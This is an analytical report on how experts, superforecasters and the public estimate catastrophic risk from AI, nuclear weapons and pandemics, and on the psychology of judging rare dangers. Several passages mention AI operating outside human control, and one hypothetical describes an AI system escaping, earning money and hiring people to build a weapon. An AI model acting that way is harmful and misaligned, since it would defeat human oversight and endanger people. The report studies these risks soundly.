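Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on how people respond to incidents. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that major damage would not happen, partly because he expected earlier warnings to prompt better precautions. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Observers may disagree about whether that pause was the kind of correction that prevents catastrophe or was far too short. If they had agreed beforehand what a break-in and a pause would each imply about the risk, these events could have brought their estimates closer together.

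### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026, before these break-ins. Bengio and colleagues write that more than 100 experts contributed to it, and that 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely these are. Its position is that current systems cannot yet pose the full risk but are improving in relevant ways, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the website AI Governance Tracker.

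Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is more evidence than a year earlier, but still not enough to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of today's AI systems would develop into a loss of control. They want more detailed models of how it could happen and better estimates of the uncertainty. They also find it hard to say how capable a system would have to be before governments should require precautions. Even with an agreed threshold, it might be hard to tell when a system had crossed it, because separate abilities may combine in ways that nobody understands well yet.

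## Expert and forecaster surveys: who agrees, and who has been right

Carlsmith's 5% is one person's judgement about one hazard. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates for several hazards from 169 people and paid them to debate each other. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others in existential risk generally.

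### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October and had 172 questions. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams that wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates. They could revise their own forecasts over four stages. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a much higher threshold than 10 million deaths. It counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.

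A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to pay the people who made them in 2022, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more if they were accurate. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, cites evidence of this for short-range questions but not for long-range ones.

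Reciprocal scoring can also reward people for knowing how their own group will answer. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they predicted other superforecasters better, while both groups predicted experts about equally well. High scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people.

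The experts were not a random sample, because the organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited further figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that prioritises existential risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The expert medians may therefore be higher than those of a representative sample of each field.

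### Does a record bring agreement?

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The table gives medians for separate hazards, and the experts in each row are specialists in that hazard. The pathogen figures come from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
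|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe, AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction, engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Extinction, AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

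Experts and forecasters are closest in their estimates of catastrophic risk for natural pandemics and furthest apart for AI. Nuclear weapons, with two bombings and a list of near misses, come in between. We would expect this order if a historical record brings agreement.

Extinction fits the idea less well. No hazard has ever wiped out humanity, so wide disagreement is unsurprising, but the groups disagree hardly more about AI than about nuclear weapons, and far more about engineered pathogens than about either. The hundredfold gap on pathogens is also the least reliable figure in the table, because only seven biorisk experts answered those questions at the end. The organisers put the pathogen questions in a separate survey, outside the main tournament, in case discussing them gave someone dangerous ideas.

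Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely the group thinks a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. This is only approximate, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. For AI, the result is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, so the groups disagree mostly about whether an AI catastrophe will happen. For nuclear weapons, it is 1.9% for superforecasters and 6.9% for experts, so they disagree more about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The Institute suspects that the nuclear gap comes from disagreement about nuclear winter. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

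The near-agreement on natural pandemics may also owe less to the historical record than it seems to, because participants had to judge how much of that record still applied. Participants also forecast a smaller disaster with more precedents, in which a natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Most teams started from a base rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which several converted to a 20–24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts were far lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk experts, largely because participants expected modern medicine to help. Simulations by Madhav and colleagues put the chance of a respiratory pandemic with 100 million deaths at 0.6% a year, which implies about 37% over the same period.

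Participants could not agree even on the base rate for a nuclear catastrophe. The most common choice was zero. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two events in 77 years, and some excluded the Second World War as an outlier, which brought the count back to zero. One team noted that these choices can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

### Why debate did not close the gap

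The organisers expected the experts and superforecasters to converge more than they did. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* summarises the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would settle on good predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

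Some of the reasons were mundane. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details in the meantime. The dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, identified only by usernames. Another participant wanted to set up calls because written threads seemed too limited for such complicated questions.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller format, an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the risk from AI over the next century worked together to find out why. Here too, the participants still disagreed afterward, and their disagreement seems to have come more from their initial assumptions than from the facts they had.

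The original tournament supports the same conclusion. Participants who were most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-term indicators. One reader of the results thought they really disagreed about whether to reason from the details of AI itself or from how comparable fears have usually turned out. Someone who takes the second approach can accept every fact about a new AI model and still think that a prediction of extinction needs extraordinary evidence.

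Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. Some of the participants also answered a survey after the tournament. In the tournament, the superforecasters among them had given a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts 2%, a ninefold difference. In the survey, the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The medians for extinction by 2100 rose to 1% and 6%, a sixfold difference. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. So the groups also disagree about how quickly extinction would follow AGI, and rather less about whether it would eventually happen.

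Bayes' theorem shows why two groups can share evidence and still disagree. Suppose both see something that is three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A superforecaster at 0.38% should move to 1.1%, and an expert at 3% should move to 8.5%. Both have updated correctly, but the expert's figure is still more than seven times the superforecaster's.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This could reflect a general view of how fragile the world is, or a habit of giving larger numbers, but facts about AI can't easily explain it.

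The groups were closer on how to allocate resources. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could think AI less dangerous than nuclear weapons but still think too few people were working on it.

### Who was right about the first three years

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The biggest surprises were in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

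| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions on long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one result, which favours the experts' view of AI by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four were independent, together they would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

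Experts' forecasts for green technology were less accurate than superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 320,000, but the total was 10,000. Experts also expected faster progress in AI than superforecasters did, and there they were closer to the outcome. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

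Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would also score well on an unprecedented catastrophe in every year before it happened.

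Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. The gain in accuracy is a good reason to prefer a group's median to any one member's opinion, but the median can't remove an error that most of the group shares, as both groups found with AI.

Neither the superforecasters' track record nor the experts' knowledge gave them an advantage on these questions. The Institute also checked whether more accurate participants tended to give higher or lower estimates of long-range risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. If the most accurate participants had tended towards one view of extinction risk, that would have been some reason to adopt it, but the results don't favour either group's figures. They also don't show that the figures are worthless,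 because 38 mostly short-range questions are a weak test of judgement about 2100.

A superforecaster who gave a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% if AGI exists by 2070, should raise the first figure after learning that AI is progressing faster than expected. But even certainty that AGI will exist by 2070 would raise it only to 1%. To go higher, the superforecaster would have to change their mind about how dangerous AGI is, and scores on mathematics problems provide little evidence about that.

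The next large batch of forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. The extinction forecasts for 2030 won't help test either group, because both expect humanity to survive past that date.

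*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, though they did not have an advantage on every topic. Expertise can therefore help over decades, at least for events that have happened several times before.

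### Surveys of nuclear risk

In October 2024, Williams, Karger and colleagues published *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the US public said 10%. The experts and superforecasters spent a median of nine hours each and wrote a median of about 4,200 words of explanation.

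The superforecasters' 2024 estimate of a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people by 2045 is hard to reconcile with the tournament two years earlier, in which superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance of nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Any such event would also kill 10 million people, so the 2024 estimate should be higher, and the five extra years account for only about 0.3 percentage points. The samples were different, and people may have been more afraid during the tournament, which took place in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Still, a threshold about 80 times lower should have raised the estimate. The experts' estimates are at least consistent, with 3.4% for the larger disaster by 2050 and 5% for the smaller one by 2045.

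Earlier surveys covered different events, and their results vary even more. In the 1997 survey, the median expert gave a 29% chance of nuclear war within 50 years, and the median non-expert gave 30%. In 2005, 79 specialists in proliferation and national security gave a median probability of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack followed, but if the 20% estimate was right, there was an 80% chance of no attack, so the forecast may have been good.

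Williams and colleagues also asked which events would change people's forecasts. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it and Iran acquiring nuclear weapons would raise it by half, and gave each of these two events a 25% chance of happening by 2030. Summits between rivals, a North Korean nuclear test and even the accidental explosion of a weapon would not change the median forecast.

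Answers like these are easier to use than a bare 5% because they show how the estimate should change later. If an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% chance of happening by 2030 and would raise the risk from 5% to 10%, the risk without an invasion must be about 3.3% for the weighted average to be 5%. If no invasion has happened by 2030, the expert should lower the estimate accordingly, and colleagues can check whether they did.

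The survey also allows a rough estimate of what a policy is worth. The median expert thought that a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and that $500 million spent promoting it would raise its chance of being adopted from 15% to 25%. Multiplying these figures by the 5% risk gives a reduction of 0.125 percentage points, or 12,500 expected deaths from a disaster that kills 10 million. That is $40,000 per life saved. The superforecasters' medians give about $420,000. The disagreement about probability changes the price tenfold, but both prices are low by the standards of most rich governments, so a government would not have to settle the disagreement before deciding. (Medians from different questions don't strictly multiply, and the chance of adoption is a guess as well.)

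### Asking about very small probabilities

The groups differ most at probabilities far below 1%, where people are least used to giving numbers. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. In a follow-up, they asked the same sample to answer in the form "a 1 in X chance", and this time gave ten examples for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

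Neither answer looks like a settled belief. The percentage format may raise people's estimates, because the numbers that come to mind run from 1 to 99. The examples may have lowered them, since several were extremely rare events. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes is hundreds of times lower than the superforecasters' median of 1 in 23,000 for natural hazards alone.

An Institute employee, replying to readers in a personal capacity, expected the change of format to affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could be smaller and still be very large, since the public's answers had shifted nearly a millionfold. If the change lowered experts' answers even a thousandfold, their 3% for extinction from AI would become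 about 1 in 33,000. Testing this would be inexpensive, and the result could do more than another round of debate to change how much weight the expert medians deserve.

Estimates of very small probabilities tend to err upward because they have little room to err downward. If the true chance is 0.1%, an estimate can be at most 0.1 percentage points too low, but up to 99.9 points too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect. If nine people correctly answer 0.1% and a tenth answers 5%, their average is 0.59%, nearly six times too high. The median is still 0.1%, which is one argument for reporting medians. But a median doesn't help when most people round up to the same number. In the tournament's public survey, the median chance of extinction by nuclear weapons was 1% both by 2030 and by 2050, which suggests that many people treated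 1% as the smallest answer available. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 was 0.001%.

People also round small risks down to zero. Biorisk experts in the tournament predicted how many times a biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, and their median was zero both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. Yet experts in the later survey gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The answers are consistent if most of the danger comes after 2050 or from laboratory accidents. Both groups of experts were also small. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific ways a catastrophe could start.

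Question format also affects how people report ordinary probabilities. In health surveys, people often answer "fifty-fifty" to an open question about their chances, but do so less often when they can mark a point on a visual scale. Researchers have done very little work on which format produces the most accurate estimates for rare catastrophes, and in 2025 the Institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its planned projects.

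### What a precise number is worth

In 1961, US military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance" of success. He took this as encouragement, but according to Williams and colleagues, they had meant about 30%. A number would have prevented the misunderstanding, but it would have been worth giving only if the chiefs could tell a 30% chance from a 50% chance.

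On ordinary political questions, forecasters can make finer distinctions than a handful of verbal categories can express. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), Friedman, Baker and colleagues used 764,448 forecasts that 1,718 people had made on 288 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded the forecasts to coarser scales, like the verbal categories that intelligence agencies use, and measured the loss of accuracy. Rounding consistently made the forecasts worse, so the extra digits were not just noise. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons. The published version, from 2018, reached the same conclusion.

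Forecasters with more skill, effort, experience and training lost more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded, whereas being good with numbers made little difference. This suggests that forecasters can learn to be precise. Everyone gave percentages, which the researchers later rounded, so the study did not directly compare people who used words with people who used numbers.

This does not justify the second digit in 0.074%. The forecasters in the study got answers quickly and could learn from them, while the tournament participants will never see most of theirs. Common measures of accuracy also barely reflect skill at forecasting rare events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions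 about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the other questions scores about 0.1 and ranks higher, so choosing experts on catastrophe by their Brier scores could easily favor the wrong person.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) object more broadly in *The Probability Conflation* that a forecast on a yes-or-no question gives only the probability that damage will pass some threshold, while a government also needs to know how far past it the damage might go. When harm has a heavy tail, a modest error in the probability becomes a larger error in the size. Under the power law that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics, halving the probability roughly triples the corresponding death toll, so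 an expert who says 1% when the truth is 0.5% is wrong about the toll by a factor of about three.

Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, and his colleagues had already argued that the two approaches complement each other. They designed their programme to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, not to measure the tails of distributions. That is a fair defence of the programme, but it is also a reason for caution about superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, because extinction lies further out in the tail than anything in their track record.

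## Experiments and polls: what makes a rare danger believable to the public

Most people hear about a possible catastrophe from the news or conversation, without a calculation or forecasting record to judge it by. Psychologists have run many experiments on what makes an event seem likely to people in that position. The volunteers were mostly students and the events mostly ordinary, such as exams and car accidents, so applying the results to human extinction takes some guesswork.

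### Base rates that look like causes

*Causal schemas in judgments under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1980) describes a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness gets the colour right 80% of the time. People typically put the chance that the cab was Blue at 80%, as if the mix of cabs made no difference. If each colour's share of accidents matches its share of cabs, then in 100 such accidents the witness would recognise 12 of the 15 Blue cabs and mistake 17 of the 85 Green ones for Blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs the witness called Blue would be Blue, so the correct answer is 41%.

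In another version, the two companies are the same size but Green cabs cause 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic is identical, yet the typical answer fell to around 60%. Unlike a company's share of the cabs, an accident rate gives people reason to think that Green drivers are careless, which would help explain the crash.

Ajzen (1977), in *Intuitive theories of events and the effects of base-rate information on prediction*, found the same pattern with exam results. Volunteers read a short description of a student and judged how likely that student was to have passed. Some learned that 75% of the class had failed, which suggests a hard exam. Others learned that the student came from a group that a researcher had deliberately selected so that 75% had failed. The failure rate influenced the first set of volunteers more, although it was equally informative in both cases.

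Some of this neglect may be reasonable. The Green company might keep most of its cabs off the road at night, and then its share of all cabs would be the wrong base rate to use. An accident rate is more relevant to judging the crash.

When people explain an event, they look for a mechanism before they look for a pattern. In *The role of covariation versus mechanism information in causal attribution*, Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995) gave students brief descriptions of events, such as a traffic accident a woman named Kim had the night before, and let them ask for any information they wanted. The students mostly asked about possible mechanisms, such as whether Kim was drunk or the road was icy. They seldom asked whether Kim often had accidents, or whether other drivers had them on the same road.

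If these results carry over to catastrophes, a rate such as one supereruption every 15,000 years would probably persuade people less than an account of how magma builds up under a volcano. People would probably also ask how AI could kill everyone before asking how often anything similar has happened. A confident answer could satisfy them even if no one has tested it.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

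An earthquake that causes a deadly flood cannot be more probable than a deadly flood from any cause. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in the coming year. Some judged a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others judged an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The average was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for the one with the earthquake. (Both are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.)

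Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated, on average, a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though it required an additional event, because the invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations.

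People make this error less often when they think about counts. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked volunteers what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only about 25% did. Cases of something that has never happened are harder to count, so thinking about counts may not help much with extinction.

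A similar pattern appeared in an April 2023 poll by YouGov. It first asked 1,000 Americans about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic and 46% about AI. So at least 23% of the sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, though the end of humanity had not concerned them a few questions earlier. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy. The poll is weaker evidence than the flood experiment, because it measured concern rather than probability estimates, and because the list may have reminded people of dangers they took seriously but had not been thinking about.

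### Splitting a danger into named parts

People also give a category a higher total probability when someone names its members. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support theory*, asked 120 Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Some estimated the chance of a natural cause, while others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which the researchers added up. The researchers tested unnatural causes the same way.

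| Cause of death | Single estimate | Sum of named parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Listing specific causes made people's estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. The separate estimates add up to 126%, when the total cannot exceed 100%. Splitting a danger into parts therefore corrects an estimate that was too low because people forgot something, but inflates one that was already too high. For a catastrophe with no historical record, nobody knows whether the original estimate was too low or too high.

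Leaving parts out has the reverse effect. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, ending in a branch for all other problems. People assigned about 8% of failures to that last branch. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have moved those failures into the last branch, raising it to about 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. The experiment supports the critics of the American reactor study who worried about accidents that nobody had thought of, because it shows that people can underestimate what such diagrams leave out.

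### When detail is good evidence

Each student in the flood experiment saw only one of the two descriptions. The two groups' average estimates cannot both be right, because a flood from any cause must be more likely than a flood caused by an earthquake, but the experiment does not show which average is wrong. If an earthquake flood really has a 3.1% chance, the students who said 2.2% for any flood were too low because they had not thought of earthquakes. If 2.2% is right for all floods, the other group overestimated.

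A detailed story is therefore legitimate evidence when it reveals a way a disaster could happen that the listener had not considered. Suppose a woman puts the chance of a deadly flood at 2%, with hurricanes and heavy rain in mind. She then learns that an earthquake could cause one by breaking a dam, and she puts the chance of that at 0.5%. She should raise her estimate for all deadly floods to about 2.5%. If her 2% already included floods caused by earthquakes, the story should not change it, however vivid it is.

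The same test applies to catastrophes. The technical report on mirror life described how a mirror bacterium could escape immune defences, which few people outside the field had considered, so it gave most readers a reason to raise their estimates of the risk. A scenario in which an AI system escapes, earns money and hires people to build a weapon is new evidence to someone who thought software could not affect the physical world. It is much weaker evidence to someone who has already read ten similar scenarios. That person may well find the eleventh more convincing if it names a city and a date, but each of those details makes the scenario less probable.

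A story can also persuade because its weak steps are easy to miss. Readers tend to ask whether each step fits the one before it, and a plot can be coherent even when several of its steps are unlikely. Carlsmith's method of assigning a probability to every premise is more tedious, but it makes readers consider how likely each step is to fail.

### Imagination and experience

The effect of detail depends partly on how easily people can picture it. In *Imagining can heighten or lower the perceived likelihood of contracting a disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told 120 students at Arizona State University about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation.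 Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who also tried to imagine having them thought they were more likely to catch the disease if the symptoms were easy to imagine, and less likely if they were hard to imagine.

Asking people to imagine a catastrophe can backfire, because those who struggle to picture it may conclude that it won't happen. Most people can picture a mushroom cloud from films and photographs, but a gradual loss of human influence over institutions is much harder to picture. How easily people can imagine an event is a poor guide to its probability, since it depends so much on what they have watched.

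Personal experience usually makes rare dangers seem smaller. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from experience and the effect of rare events in risky choice*, had 100 students choose between gambles. Half read the odds. The other half learned them by pressing buttons and watching the results for as long as they liked before choosing. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

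Part of the reason is that the students stopped sampling early. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times. After seven tries at the risky button, a student has a 48% chance of never having seen the large loss. Everyday life gives equally small samples. A 40-year-old has a 67% chance of never having lived through an event with an annual risk of 1%. People who rely on experience tend to neglect such a danger, while people who have just read about it tend to give it too much weight. No living person has experienced a full-scale nuclear war or an extinction, so people must judge these dangers from descriptions and from the many years in which they did not happen.

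Experience with a technology differs from experience of a disaster. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain some of the difference, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that fear of AI comes mainly from unfamiliarity.

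### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials sometimes leave out error margins because they expect them to reduce public confidence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with 5,780 people across five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact such as the unemployment rate, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, and the verbal statement reduced it more.

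Those ranges were narrow and concerned things that statisticians measure regularly. Readers may react differently to an estimate of catastrophe that ranges from 1% to 40%, as Carlsmith's did. They may conclude from so wide a range that nobody knows, which is often a fair reading.

Disagreement among experts damages an estimate's credibility more than giving a range does. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) compared experiments on several kinds of uncertainty. Statistical ranges usually either had no effect on trust and belief or increased them, while reports of conflict between scientists tended to reduce them. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found that people trust two sources who give the same vague answer more than two who give precise but different answers, even when the overall uncertainty is similar.

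This is a problem for anyone trying to explain AI risk honestly. Astronomers can publish one probability of an asteroid impact with an error margin, but a fair summary of expert opinion on AI has to report that experts disagree. Quoting only one side could make the risk more believable, but it would leave readers less informed.

False alarms can lead to deaths. In *False alarms, tornado warnings, and tornado casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in American districts where a larger share of warnings were false alarms (by one standard deviation), presumably because fewer residents took shelter.

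Announcing a probability may limit this damage. In *The cry wolf effect and weather-related decision making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Moderately reducing false alarms made little difference to how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of frost improved both. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of frost has not made a mistake if the night stays warm, although several journalists treated the falling impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 as a correction. Warnings of extinction are too rare, and take too long to prove right or wrong, for anyone to learn from them as the volunteers did from frost forecasts.

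### Dread, unfamiliarity and trust

How risky a danger feels depends on more than how likely it seems. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they were. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so he summarised them with two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. Hazards score high on dread if they frighten people, could kill many at once and feel impossible to control. They score high on unknown risk if they are new, invisible or slow to do harm, or if scientists do not understand them well.

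Dread best predicted how risky the public thought something was, whereas experts' ratings followed the number of deaths more closely. Forty members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and 15 risk experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Nuclear power came first among the League's members and 20th among the experts, while X-rays came 22nd and 7th.

The lack of a known mechanism for an AI catastrophe could therefore affect people in opposite ways. It makes the catastrophe harder to picture and explain, which should make it seem less likely. But it also makes AI seem new and poorly understood, which could make the catastrophe more frightening, especially since the outcome could be about as bad as possible. People can fear a danger without thinking it probable, and a poll of how concerned they are won't distinguish the two.

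When people know little about a hazard, they rely heavily on whether they trust whoever describes or manages it. Trust is easier to lose than to gain. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) asked 103 students how various news reports would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power station. Reports of bad events, such as an accident or a cover-up, had much larger effects than reports of good ones, such as a year without safety problems.

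People who predict the end of the world start with little trust. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) asked 1,101 Americans what they thought of people who predict when the world will end. The poll took place in September 2025, shortly after the failure of a widely shared prediction that the Rapture would occur on the 23rd. One per cent called such people mostly accurate, 29% thought they were wrong but making an honest effort, 25% called them mentally unstable and 24% said they were lying. Some of the public may not distinguish them from a scientist who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe this century, although the scientist is doing something quite different.

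Warnings about AI often come from the companies that build it. A Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026 found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in AI company executives, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. This distrust may lead people to dismiss a warning as advertising for a powerful product, or it may make the danger more believable because they think the companies will be careless.

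### Experiments with messages about AI

News headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about AI's present harms, according to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The paper reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested critics' argument that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to survival, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Concern about present harms was greater than concern about catastrophe throughout.

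A headline can raise concern without explaining much about how the catastrophe would happen. The experiments can't show how long the effect lasts, and stated concern may rise just after people read an alarming headline partly because they are trying to give the expected answer.

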